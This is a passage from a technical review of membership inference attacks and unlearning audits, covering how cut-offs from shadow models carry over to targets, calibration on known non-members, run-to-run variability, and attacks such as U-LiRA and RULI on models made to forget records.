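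The harm depends on how many of the tested records are members. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, calculate precision as

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of members. They set it to 10%, because a training set is usually a small part of the population. Out of 10,000 records, 1,000 are then members, and an attack with a TPR of 5% catches 50 of them. At an FPR of 1% it also flags 90 non-members, so its precision is 36%. At 2.1% it flags about 190 non-members, and precision falls to 21%. The attacker would see 240 flagged records instead of the expected 140, but couldn't tell from the count alone whether the attack had caught more members or raised more false alarms.

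Holding the TPR at 5% isolates the effect of the false alarms. If the members' scores also rose by 0.3 and were normally distributed with the same spread, the TPR would rise to 8.9% and precision would fall only to 32%. A shift lowers precision most when it raises only the non-members' scores, which can happen when the target generalises better than the shadow models.

The shift also matters more at low false-positive rates (FPRs). If non-member scores are normally distributed, a rise of 0.3 standard deviations multiplies an FPR of 10% by 1.6, one of 0.1% by 2.6 and one of 0.001% by 3.7. Attackers who want to make confident claims therefore need a low FPR, where a cut-off tuned on shadow models is least reliable.

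Jebreel and colleagues require a precision of at least 95% before they count an attack as reliable. If one record in ten is a member, the TPR must be at least 171 times the FPR, so an attack that catches 5% of members can have an FPR of at most about 0.03%. This is a sensible standard for claims about a particular person. An auditor looking for records that need more protection can accept many more false alarms.

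### LiRA with cut-offs from shadow models

Jebreel and Sánchez measured how well LiRA's cut-offs carry over between models trained by the same recipe. For each of their 256 models, they set the cut-off at the median of those that suited the other 255. They did this for three ways of training a CIFAR-10 classifier:

- **Ordinary training** followed the original LiRA experiments, with shifted, mirrored and partly blanked-out copies of the pictures.
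- **Training against overfitting** added rotations, colour changes and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes their labels to match. It also switched off a random 10% of neurons during training and doubled the penalty on large weights.
- **Transfer learning** started from a network already trained on ImageNet and adapted it in five passes through the data, with even stronger measures against overfitting.

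The results below are for online LiRA at an intended FPR of 0.1%. The loss ratio is the average test loss divided by the average training loss, and precision is calculated assuming that one record in ten is a member.

| Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR, shadow cut-off | FPR, shadow cut-off | Precision, shadow cut-off | Precision, target's own cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 71 | 10.2% | 0.10% | 92% | 92% |
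| Against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.8% | 0.19% | 73% | 75% |
| Transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.6% | 0.11% | 37% | 37% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column come from applying the precision formula to the published TPRs.

Better training made LiRA much weaker without reducing accuracy. Precision fell to 37% because LiRA caught so few members, while taking the cut-off from other models hardly affected average precision. With ordinary training, the FPR had a standard deviation of 0.022 percentage points across targets, and most of that variation is counting noise. Each target had about 25,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% means 25 false alarms. Chance alone makes a count of 25 vary by about 5, or 0.02 percentage points.

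At an intended FPR of 0.001%, the contrast between the two kinds of cut-off looks larger, partly because a cut-off set on the target's own labels is guaranteed perfect precision. It has to exclude every non-member, since 0.001% of 25,000 non-members is a quarter of a record. Its precision was 100% in every case, while cut-offs from the shadow models gave 99.5% with ordinary training, 90.9% with training against overfitting and 70.8% with transfer learning. A median cut-off will let at least one non-member through on about half of the targets, even if all the models behave alike, and one is enough for an FPR of 0.004%.

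The attacks did fail badly on a few targets, though. For offline LiRA on the models trained against overfitting, the FPR averaged 0.262% with a standard deviation of 4.138 points. These figures would result if 255 targets had an FPR of about 0.003% and one had an FPR of about 66%. The TPR has nearly the same mean and standard deviation, so on that one target the attack apparently flagged about two thirds of members and non-members alike. The online attack's results are consistent with a milder failure, with an FPR of about 7.5% on one target.

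Using one variance for all records seems to prevent most of these failures in the online attack. On the same models, it lowered the FPR from 0.033% to 0.002%, with almost no spread, and raised the TPR from 0.22% to 0.64%. It also fixed the FPR on the transfer-learning models, where more targets contributed to the excess.

Jebreel and Sánchez's results indicate that cut-offs tuned on shadow models work for most targets trained with the same recipe but occasionally fail completely. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that even an attacker with ample resources can't set reliable cut-offs without the target's scores. The shadow models in their experiment used the same recipe as the targets, so an attacker who guesses the recipe wrong may face much larger shifts.

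### Which records the attack flags

An attack's TPR can stay steady even when the records it detects change. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with identical settings and new random seeds, retraining all 256 models each time. They counted a record as flagged in a run if LiRA detected it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it.

| Intended FPR | Average agreement between two runs | Records flagged in all 12 runs | Records flagged in any run |
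|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 50% | 367 | 4,833 |
| 0.1% | 52% | 2,748 | 18,132 |

Agreement here is the number of records that both runs flagged divided by the number that either flagged. Across all 12 runs, it was 7.6% at the lower FPR and 15.2% at the higher one. These low figures partly reflect the number of runs. Adding a run can lower agreement but never raise it, because one miss removes a record from those flagged by every run and one new detection adds a record to those flagged by any run. Agreement between two runs is a better guide to whether a second run would confirm the first.

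LiRA's ranking of the records was more stable than its list of flagged ones. The researchers ranked each record by comparing its typical likelihood ratio on models trained on it with its typical ratio on models that weren't. The top 1% contained 500 records, and two runs shared 330 of them on average. About 90% of the records that dropped out of the top 1% stayed in the top 6%. An auditor who wants to protect the most exposed records should therefore take a longer list from the ranking instead of relying on an extreme cut-off.

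### Calibrating on the target

An attacker who has records that the target certainly never trained on can set the cut-off without shadow models. The attacker scores these $n$ records on the target and uses the $k$-th highest score as the cut-off. If a tested non-member comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the cut-off with probability $k/(n+1)$. With 999 known non-members and the tenth-highest score as the cut-off, the FPR is 1% on average. The attacker doesn't need to assume that the scores follow bell curves or know the target's training recipe.

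The 1% FPR is an average over many possible sets of known non-members. For one set of 999, the actual FPR has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. With 99 known non-members and the highest score as the cut-off, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point, roughly the error that the shift of 0.3 caused in the example above. Targeting an FPR of 0.1% with the same relative accuracy as the set of 999 requires about 10,000 known non-members.

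The attack also must treat the known non-members exactly as it treats the tested records. In online LiRA, for instance, half of the shadow models must train on each known non-member too, or the two sets of scores won't be comparable.

Having a few training-set members among the supposed non-members is less serious. Their high scores raise the cut-off, so the attack misses some members but produces fewer false positives. In the example, if 10% of the calibration records were really members, the FPR would be about 0.7% instead of 1%. A random sample of the population can therefore be used for calibration when only a small part of the population was in the training set.

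#### Quantile regression

A single cut-off also doesn't account for some records being harder than others. In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) instead train a model to predict a separate cut-off for each record. They train it on known non-members and their scores on the target, without shadow models. The score is the target's raw output for the correct label minus its highest raw output for any other label.

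To get an FPR of $\alpha$, the attacker trains the model to predict $q(x)$, the score that a share $\alpha$ of non-members similar to record $x$ would exceed. The training minimises the pinball loss, which for an actual score $s$ is

$$\max\{\alpha\,(q(x)-s),\ (1-\alpha)\,(s-q(x))\}$$

With $\alpha$ at 1%, predicting too low adds 99 times as much loss as predicting too high by the same amount, so the average loss is lowest when about 1% of the scores lie above the prediction. The attacker flags a tested record if its score on the target is at least $q(x)$.

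This design achieves the intended FPR on average over non-members if the known non-members come from the same distribution as the tested ones and the model's predictions remain accurate on new records. The predictions may be less accurate on new records if the model has overfitted its calibration records. The attacker can check by holding some known non-members out of training and counting how many the attack flags.

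On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, quantile regression beat LiRA at every false-positive rate. Bertran and colleagues ran LiRA themselves with up to eight and took the results for 64 shadow models from the original LiRA paper. On CIFAR-10, quantile regression beat a single cut-off but not LiRA. Quantile regression has to learn which pictures are difficult from one model's scores, and a small dataset gives it few examples. But Thaker and colleagues found that it did better than LiRA when a whole class was missing from the shadow data.

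The attacker may be able to choose between the two methods without knowing any of the target's members. In all the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, the method whose cut-offs had the lowest pinball loss was also the best attack. The attacker can measure this loss on the target itself, using only known non-members that neither method was trained on.

#### Score transport

Often the only known non-members are records from a different source, such as articles published after the target's training ended. They may score lower than the training records simply because they cover new subjects. *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for auditors whose known non-members come from a different distribution than their known members.

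1. The auditor runs all the records through a separate pretrained network, which turns each into a list of numbers describing its content.
2. From the known non-members, the auditor learns how the attack score depends on those numbers.
3. The auditor applies this relationship to the content of the members. The result estimates how records like the members would have scored if the target had never trained on them.
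4. The auditor compares these estimated scores with the members' real ones.

The method has two versions. One predicts the average score for a given kind of content and adds the leftover variation seen among the non-members. The other uses quantile regression to predict the whole distribution of scores, so it can also handle changes in their spread.

Both versions assume that non-members with the same content numbers have the same distribution of scores, regardless of source. They also require non-members similar to every kind of member, because otherwise the learned relationship has to be extrapolated to new content. Yang and colleagues add a safety margin for the error this causes. They sort the non-members by how far they lie in the members' direction, fit the relationship on those furthest from the members, and test it on those closest to them, where the true scores are known. They repeat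 this over different distances to measure how fast the error grows, then subtract a high estimate of the error at the distance to the members. This works only if the real error is no worse than the errors in these tests.

They report leakage as a lower bound on $\mu$. $\mu=0$ means no leakage, and $\mu=1$ means an attacker's task is as hard as telling which of two equally wide bell curves a single number was drawn from when their means are one standard deviation apart.

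| Target's training data | Known non-members | Bound with matching non-members | Bound after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Strongly brightened pictures | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Photographs from DomainNet | Paintings of the same objects | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| ArXiv papers from February 2023 | ArXiv papers from February 2026 | 1.49 | 1.37 or 1.39 |

Without correction, the brightened pictures gave a bound of 1.51, about twice the correct figure. The corrected bounds err on the low side, which is the safe direction, but on CIFAR-10 the corrected audit missed almost half of what an audit with matching non-members would have found.

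The table shows the better version for each image dataset and both versions for the papers. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the larger of the two corrected bounds, which brings back a little of the optimism that comes from picking the best result. If each bound is too high 5% of the time, the larger one could be too high up to 10% of the time. Making each bound stricter would fix this. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee under assumptions an auditor could realistically verify.

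Score transport corrects an estimate of total leakage but doesn't set a cut-off for individual records. An attacker could try to set one by applying the learned relationship to the tested records and taking the score that 1% of the predicted non-member scores exceed, but the experiments don't test this.

### How much one run can mislead

A cut-off with exactly the right FPR still leaves a lot to luck. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, fixed the target and built the same attack several times with different random seeds. They set each version's FPR using the target's true answers, so any disagreement came from the attacks and not from badly placed cut-offs. They used three measures:

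- **Consistency** is the average agreement between pairs of versions, calculated as in the LiRA runs above.
- **Coverage** is the set of members that at least one version catches.
- **Stability** is the set of members that every version catches.

They tested seven attacks, including LiRA with 20 shadow models. At an FPR of 10%, average consistency was below 0.4 for every attack except a plain loss cut-off, which involves no randomness. If two versions flag equally many records, a consistency of 0.4 means that 57% of each version's list also appears on the other's. The disagreement came mainly from how each version divided the attacker's data among its shadow models. Starting the networks from different random weights made little difference, and adding shadow models raised consistency only slightly.

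At an FPR of 1%, the three best attacks covered about five times as many members with many versions as with a single version. Stability, the number of members that every version caught, was below 50 of 15,000 for most attacks, and below 10 at an FPR of 0.1%. An owner who finds that one version misses a record has therefore learned little about whether another attacker would miss it too.

However, coverage exaggerates the danger because false alarms also accumulate. If six versions each wrongly flag 1% of non-members and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag nearly 6%. A fair comparison holds the combined FPR fixed, as Wang and colleagues did with six versions of LiRA on CIFAR-10. At a combined FPR of 0.1%, combining the versions by coverage left the TPR unchanged at 0.5%. Requiring all six to agree raised it to 1.1%, and a majority vote raised it to 1.2%.

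Combining different attacks helped more. The best single attack identified 1.0% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.1%. Taking a majority vote within each of four attacks, then flagging every record selected by any of the four votes, identified 5.6%. These results also use the target's true membership labels to set the FPR. An outsider would have to set the cut-offs for all four attacks using shadow models or known non-members, and one bad cut-off could add many false positives to the combined list.

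### Stating an expected range

An auditor can say in advance how well an attack will probably do on one hidden target by trying it on fresh shadow models.

1. Freeze the whole attack, including the cut-off or the rule for setting it.
2. Train $m$ fresh shadow models by the usual recipe, each with its own random training set and starting point.
3. Treat each as the target. Test as many records as the real test will have, with the same share of members, so that the results include the same amount of counting noise.
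4. Calculate the average result $\bar{x}$ and the standard deviation $s$, and state the range

$$\bar{x}\ \pm\ t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}}$$

Here $t$ is a standard statistical multiplier, which is 2.26 for a 95% range with ten models. If the AUC averages 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the range is 0.58 to 0.72. The range for the average AUC over many targets is narrower, at 0.63 to 0.67. An auditor can easily report this narrower range by mistake, but needs the wider one to predict the result on a single target.

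The formula assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve, which is reasonable for AUC but not for a TPR near zero. On the models that Jebreel and Sánchez trained against overfitting, online LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.001% varied so much that two standard deviations below the average is negative. In such cases it is better to report the lowest and highest results. The target is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ ranks among the results, so it falls between the two extremes with probability $(m-1)/(m+1)$. That is 82% for ten models, 90% for 19 and 95% for 39. Training 39 CIFAR-10 models takes only a few hours, but few auditors could train as many large language models.

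Neither range describes the worst case. Offline LiRA seems to have flagged two thirds of the records on one target. If one target in 256 behaves this way, there is a 96% chance that a set of ten fresh models includes none.

More importantly, the range doesn't account for mismatch between the fresh models and the target, because all the fresh models share the attacker's guesses about how the target was trained. If those guesses are wrong, the range may be centred on the wrong value. Training more models by the same recipe would make the estimate of the range more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

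The auditor can roughly estimate the effect by repeating the test on models from other plausible recipes, without retuning the attack. Suppose three recipes give average AUCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.57, each with the same spread as before. The combined range is 0.50 to 0.72, which is a more realistic forecast when the auditor doesn't know the target's recipe. It still doesn't account for recipes the auditor didn't think of.

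An owner who knows the training records can roughly predict a model's vulnerability from its loss ratio, without running an attack. Across 41 training configurations, Jebreel and Sánchez found that models with higher loss ratios were more vulnerable to online LiRA. They describe the relationship as monotonic, but their main results include exceptions. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA caught 15.8% of members on an ordinary CIFAR-100 model with a loss ratio of 10, but 10.3% on the CIFAR-10 model with a ratio of 71. A low ratio can also mean that the model has learned almost nothing. One configuration with a very strong penalty on large weights had a ratio of 1.00 and a test accuracy of 19%.

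### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The attack scores lower on fresh shadow models than on the tuning models | Selection optimism | Compare the two averages, with the attack frozen |
| The attack flags far more or far fewer records than expected | A cut-off that doesn't suit the target | Count how many known non-members exceed it |
| Known non-members score differently on the target and on the shadow models | The wrong training recipe | Train shadow models by other recipes and compare again |
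| The attack flags nearly everything in one class | A class missing from the shadow data | Compare the flagged share class by class |
| Known non-members from another source score much lower than all the tested records | Different kinds of records | See whether a classifier can separate the two groups without using the target |
| The number of flagged records is steady, but the list changes from run to run | Many records close to the cut-off | Rebuild the attack with new seeds and compare the rankings |
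| The result on the target lies outside the expected range | Mismatch or, rarely, an unusual target | Run the frozen attack on models from other recipes |

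## Attacks on models that have been made to forget

A membership attacker has to guess how the owner trained the target. If the target has been made to forget some records, the attacker must also guess which records the owner removed and how, because the shadow models have to go through the same removal. A wrong guess about the training or the removal makes the shadow models less like the target, and the attack may then miss clear traces of the removed records.

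### What the shadow pipeline has to copy

The shadow pipeline for a forgetting attack has four steps.

1. The attacker trains original shadow models, as for a membership attack.
2. From each model's training set, the attacker picks a forget set, guessing how many records the owner removed and of what kind.
3. The attacker runs an unlearning method on each model, guessing the method, its settings and when the owner stopped it.
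4. The attacker queries the resulting models with removed, retained and never-used records and fits the attack to the outputs.

The trace a removed record leaves can depend on which other records the owner removed with it. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that they call vulnerable because LiRA detects them easily. One of the unlearning methods they tested raises the model's loss on the forget set and then fine-tunes on the retain set. When the owner used it to remove only vulnerable pictures, the attack had an AUC of 0.61. When the owner removed them together with pictures that LiRA can hardly detect, the AUC on the vulnerable ones rose to 0.76. These are single runs, but the AUC also rose, from 0.57 to 0.74, with SCRUB, which pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original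 model's while holding the other predictions steady. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that in a mixed batch the averaged update is too weak to erase the vulnerable pictures.

Hayes and colleagues also note that some forgetting methods work much worse on small forget sets. In the French contest's forgetting task, the owner had removed whole aircraft families. Owners may also remove records repeatedly as requests arrive. In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues removed 1% of a CIFAR-10 training set at a time. One method, BadTeach, soon reduced the model to random guessing, while others kept or improved its accuracy. Shadow models that have been through one round of removal may therefore be a poor guide to a target that has been through twenty.

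A wrong guess about the unlearning method can even reverse the attack's ranking. Suppose that never-used records have an average rescaled confidence of 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Unlearning on the shadow models is too gentle and leaves removed records at an average of 3, so the attacker learns to treat high confidence as a sign of removal and gets an AUC of 0.76 on those models. The target's owner used a harsher method that pushed removed records down to an average of 1. Removed records are just as easy to distinguish on the target, but the attack still treats high confidence as a sign of removal, so its AUC is 0.24. A single model can have some records that are unlearned too little and others that are unlearned too much, because records are unlearned at different rates.

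### Three questions about a removed record

Studies of unlearning often treat three questions as one.

| Question | What the attacker or auditor compares |
|---|---|
| Was the record ever used? | Removed and retained records with never-used ones |
| Was it removed? | Removed records with retained and never-used ones |
| Does the model differ from one retrained without it? | The unlearned model's outputs with those of retrained models |

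If a model is fully retrained without a record, nobody can tell from the new model alone whether the record was once used. But an attacker who saved the earlier model's outputs can compare them with the new model's outputs and may be able to tell that the record was used and then removed.

An unlearning method can also hide removed records fairly well yet leave the model different from a retrained one. Sparsity-based unlearning drives many of a model's weights to zero and fine-tunes it on the retained records. When Naderloui and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, their attack distinguished removed vulnerable pictures from never-used ones with only 54% accuracy. A second test, which compared outputs from unlearned and retrained models, was right 81% of the time. In a related test, the sparse model correctly labelled only 45% of the vulnerable pictures it was supposed to keep, compared with 96%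 for a retrained model. A large difference from a retrained model is therefore a reason to doubt the unlearning method, but it doesn't prove that the removed records can be identified.

### Attackers who see the model before and after

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* as the first study of the information that unlearning leaks. Their attacker queries the original and unlearned versions of a classifier with the same record, then joins the two lists of probabilities or takes their difference. A second classifier, trained for the attack, then predicts from the result whether the record was used and then removed or never used.

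To produce examples of removal, the attacker trains an original shadow model, deletes one record from its training data, retrains from scratch and queries both models with the deleted record. Chen and colleagues used 20 original models and 100 retrained versions of each. Fewer would have been enough in their test with decision trees on census data, where the AUC levelled off at five original models and the number of retrained versions hardly affected it.

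On the same census data, an ordinary membership attack on the original decision tree had an AUC of 0.497, while the before-and-after attack had an AUC of 0.882. Deleting a record therefore exposed it, although it had been safe before. Chen and colleagues think trees are especially vulnerable because deleting one record can change a tree's structure. The before-and-after attack had an AUC of only 0.511 against a small image network trained on handwritten digits.

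The experiments also covered cases where the shadow models differ from the target. Insta-NY and Insta-LA are related datasets, and STL-10 contains images in ten classes.

| Shadow models | Target | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Insta-NY | Decision tree, Insta-NY | 0.944 |
| Decision tree, Insta-NY | Decision tree, Insta-LA | 0.931 |
| Logistic regression, Insta-NY | Decision tree, Insta-NY | 0.927 |
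| Logistic regression, Insta-NY | Logistic regression, Insta-NY | 0.986 |
| Decision tree, Insta-NY | Logistic regression, Insta-NY | 0.964 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.881 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, STL-10 | 0.813 |

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of the wrong architecture by comparing 0.986 with 0.927, but those two results have different targets. When the target is the same, the wrong architecture lowers the result by only about 0.02, whichever of the two architectures the target uses. The drop of 0.068 for DenseNet, an image network, also comes from comparing results on different targets. Without an attack both tuned and run on STL-10, it isn't clear how much of that drop comes from mismatch and how much from STL-10 models being harder to attack.

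In all these tests, both the owner and the attacker retrained from scratch. The tests show that the attack still works with different data and architectures, but not whether it works with a different unlearning method.

#### A different unlearning method

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* presents an attack called TC-UMIA, which sorts records into removed, retained and never used. The attack needs only the probability the model assigns to a record's correct label before and after unlearning. Before unlearning, this probability should be higher for removed and retained records than for never-used ones. Unlearning should then lower it more for removed records than for retained ones. A small neural network learns from shadow models how to separate the three groups.

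The paper reports that TC-UMIA remains effective when the shadow models' architecture, data or unlearning method differs from the target's. This is encouraging for attackers who don't know how the owner removed the records, but an attack can lose a good deal of accuracy and still be effective. The paper warns that a different unlearning method can make the shadow models behave differently from the target.

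The paper's main results show how much the trace varies between methods. The table gives TC-UMIA's F1-score, which combines precision and recall, on removed CIFAR-100 records. SISA splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each and retrains only the models affected by a deletion.

| Unlearning method | F1-score on removed records |
|---|---|
| SISA | 85% |
| Full retraining | 80% |
| Sparsity | 77% |
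| SCRUB | 71% |
| Gradient ascent | 68% |

An attacker can estimate how much a wrong guess about the unlearning method weakens the attack by fitting the attack on each method in turn and testing it on shadow models unlearned by the other methods. As with the architectures, a fair comparison is between attacks on the same kind of target.

Unlearning can also change how exposed the retained records are. On CIFAR-10, the share of retained records that an older membership attack correctly labelled as members rose from 80% to over 90% after retraining. Without the matching false-positive rate, this isn't conclusive, because the attack may have flagged more records of every kind. But Hayes and colleagues, who attacked records individually, also found that SCRUB and sparsity-based unlearning increased leakage for over half of the retained records.

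#### The attacks under equal settings

New attacks on models that have been made to forget tend to beat earlier ones in their designers' own experiments. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran several under the same conditions in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*. In the membership tests below, the target was a ResNet-18 image classifier and the owner removed records by retraining. The two attacks from Lu and colleagues (2022) use adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to change a model's prediction.

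| Attack | Outputs the attacker sees | Chest X-rays | CelebA faces | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership attack on the original model | All probabilities | 0.482 | 0.517 | 0.486 |
| Chen and colleagues | All probabilities | 0.600 | 0.723 | 0.660 |
| Chen and colleagues | Label only | 0.504 | 0.543 | 0.519 |
| Lu and colleagues, first attack | Label only | 0.793 | 0.725 | 0.952 |
| Lu and colleagues, second attack | Label only | 0.772 | 0.699 | 0.933 |

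With equal settings, how far the first attack by Lu and colleagues outperforms the one by Chen and colleagues depends heavily on the data. On CIFAR-10 it leads by 0.29, though it uses less of the model's output. On CelebA, the two are practically tied when Chen and colleagues' attack uses all the probabilities.

The table also shows how a failed attack can mislead a model's owner. Chen and colleagues concluded that publishing only the predicted label effectively prevents their attack, and the benchmark confirms this. An owner relying on that test would have considered a label-only service safe, but the later attacks identify removed CIFAR-10 pictures almost perfectly from labels alone.

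### Attackers who see only the result

Many owners would not leave the old model available after a deletion. U-LiRA, in which the IN models have trained on a record and then unlearned it, needs only the unlearned version of the target. (*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* lists it as using both models, but the definition by Hayes and colleagues gives the attacker only the second.)

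The attack takes a lot of computation because any one record is rarely in the forget set. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, then unlearned 40 different forget sets from each, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. Each forget set held 200 pictures from a single class of 5,000, so any given picture was in about 4% of the forget sets. They used half of the unlearned models as shadow models and half as targets. A given picture had been unlearned in about 205 of the shadow models, and at least 128 of these remained after they discarded failed runs.

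The 40 unlearned versions of one original model share its quirks, so an auditor who copies this design should keep them all on the same side of the split. Hayes and colleagues did this in a test without unlearning, with 128 originals on each side. For the main split, they say only that they divided the 10,240 unlearned models. If versions of the same original ended up on both sides, the attack's score may be somewhat too high.

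Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA with a simpler attack that had the unusual advantage of training on labelled outputs from the target itself. The simpler attack's accuracy still fell below 55% on models unlearned with SCRUB or sparsity, which on its own would suggest that these methods had nearly succeeded. U-LiRA generally did better, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the weaker attacks common in the field make unlearning look substantially more protective than it is.

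Grimes and colleagues suggest offline LiRA as an alternative that takes less compute. It uses no IN models, so the attacker doesn't have to copy the unlearning method. But because it tests for unusually high confidence, it will miss records for which the owner's method has pushed the model's confidence below the level for records never used in training.

#### RULI

RULI, the attack by Naderloui and colleagues, needs fewer shadow models because it fixes the tested records in advance. In each of 90 shadow models, a third of these records are used in training and then removed, a third are used and kept, and a third are never used. The roles rotate, so every record has 30 observations in each role. RULI fits a smooth curve to each set of observations without assuming a bell shape.

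It then computes two likelihood ratios from an output $o$:

$$\Lambda=\frac{p(o\mid\text{used, then removed})}{p(o\mid\text{never used, other records removed})}$$

$$\Psi=\frac{p(o\mid\text{used, then removed})}{p(o\mid\text{never used, nothing removed})}$$

The first test checks whether an outsider can distinguish a removed record from one that was never used. Both of its curves come from models that have gone through unlearning, so any general effect of unlearning cancels out. The second test checks whether the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one, so a general effect of unlearning counts as a difference.

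Naderloui and colleagues criticise U-LiRA for mixing the two tests by comparing an unlearned target with retrained models. The algorithm that Hayes and colleagues printed does this, but in their experiment they seem to have taken both sets of observations from unlearned models, which would make their comparison nearly the same as $\Lambda$. Naderloui and colleagues reimplemented U-LiRA from the printed algorithm, so the results below may underestimate U-LiRA. They are for SCRUB on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs.

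| Attack | Records tested | Accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random pictures from one class | 53.8% | 1.1% |
| RULI | Random pictures from one class | 53.3% | 1.7% |
| U-LiRA | Vulnerable pictures | 62.8% | 8.6% |
| RULI | Vulnerable pictures | 65.5% | 11.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from testing vulnerable pictures, which were removed along with well-protected ones, and much less comes from the new likelihood ratio. With sparsity-based unlearning, U-LiRA did slightly better than RULI on the vulnerable pictures. An owner can easily choose which records to test by first running LiRA on the original model. An outsider usually has no say in which records the owner removes, so these results describe a bad case rather than the typical risk.

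RULI takes less computation than U-LiRA, though the difference is probably smaller than claimed. For 1,200 tested records with 30 removals each, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that RULI takes 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, compared with about 270 times for U-LiRA. The 36 seems to come from multiplying 30 models by an overhead of 1.2. But their design needs 90 models to provide 30 removals per record, which would raise the figure for RULI to about 108 times.

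### Measuring forgetting without shadow models

*SMI*, which argues that removed records resemble neither members nor never-used records, proposes to avoid shadow models altogether.

The method works on the model's internal features. The auditor computes the features of three groups, which are known members, known non-members and removed records, and looks for the mixture of the first two that best matches the third:

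$$F_{\text{removed}}\approx(1-\rho)\,F_{\text{member}}+\rho\,F_{\text{never used}}$$

The estimated forgetting rate is $\rho$. One version matches the covariances of the features, and another, SMI-M, matches the distributions more fully.

The main test used fully retrained models, for which the correct rate is 100%. Across the six main settings, SMI-M gave 90% to 94%, LiRA 84% to 90% and RULI 73% to 90%. SMI-M gave lower rates for approximate unlearning methods, such as 76% for SCRUB and 33% for Fisher on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. It took about four seconds once the features were available, while training one shadow model took 41 minutes.

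The comparison with trained attacks is not quite fair, because their forgetting rate is just the share of removed records they classify as never used. Suppose an attack classifies 88% of known non-members and 5% of known members that way. On a fully retrained model it will report a forgetting rate of about 88%, but the auditor already knows its error rates and can correct for them:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

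$q$ is the share of removed records classified as never used, and $a$ and $b$ are the same shares for known non-members and known members. With $q=a=0.88$ and $b=0.05$, the corrected rate is 100%. An attack with this correction might match or beat SMI-M.

The theoretical argument is also weaker than the paper claims. Its proof adds a term to an upper bound on the attack's error, but a higher bound doesn't show that the error itself is higher. Removed records also can't always occupy a different position from never-used ones, because a fully retrained model has seen neither. If removed records resemble neither the training records nor the never-used ones, a mixture of those two groups describes them poorly. Harsh unlearning could push removed records beyond the never-used ones, and SMI might then report complete forgetting even though the records are easy to identify.

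SMI is most useful to an owner who wants a quick estimate for a whole group of records. It requires access to the model's internals, and about 200 removed records for a stable result. It can't identify which records remain, and a forgetting rate of 75% could mean that a quarter of the records are fully intact or that all of them are partly forgotten.

### A control with known incomplete forgetting

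An attack on a model that has been made to forget may fail because the owner removed the records successfully or because the shadow pipeline is too unlike the target. To tell which, the auditor needs a model known to contain traces of the records.

The usual control is a model with no unlearning, which Grimes and colleagues call the identity baseline. An attack that fails on this model is clearly too weak, but an attack that succeeds on it can still miss the weaker traces that remain after unlearning. In the results of Hayes and colleagues, U-LiRA and the simpler attack both had accuracies above 78% without unlearning, yet the simpler attack missed the traces left by SCRUB.

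A better control has incomplete forgetting that the owner creates on purpose:

1. The owner picks a set of records like those in a real deletion request, including some vulnerable ones, and an equally large set of comparable never-used records.
2. Using the target's real training recipe, the owner trains one model without any of the chosen records and another with a random quarter of them left in. The second model has forgotten exactly three quarters of the set.
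3. The owner trains a third model on the whole set and stops the unlearning method early, which should leave a weak trace of many records. Because unlearning may already have succeeded by then, the owner confirms the trace with an attack tuned on this model's own labels.
4. The attacker tunes the attack on the shadow pipeline, freezes it and runs it on these models and the target without seeing the answers.

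The controls must come from the owner's recipe. If the attacker builds them with the shadow recipe, they will share its errors, and the attack will appear to work. For an attacker who sees only the final model, the results have these interpretations:

| Fully retrained control | Incomplete controls | Target | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Detected | Chance | Any remaining trace is probably weaker than in the controls |
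| Chance | Detected | Detected | The target has not fully forgotten the records |
| Chance | Chance | Chance | The attack or its shadow pipeline is too weak to support a conclusion |
| Above chance | Any | Any | The attack is detecting something other than past use, such as a difference between the two sets of records |

The first row changes if the attacker also has the original model, because even full retraining can then reveal a deletion. In that case, the reference level is the retrained control's score instead of chance.

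Building these controls requires retraining, which unlearning was supposed to avoid. An owner can build them once for each unlearning method, perhaps on a smaller model, instead of for every request. Running the attack on the target itself is a check that takes less compute. The owner knows which records the target retained, and the attack should at least distinguish those from records that were never used. Like the identity baseline, this check can expose a useless attack but can't show that an attack is sensitive enough.

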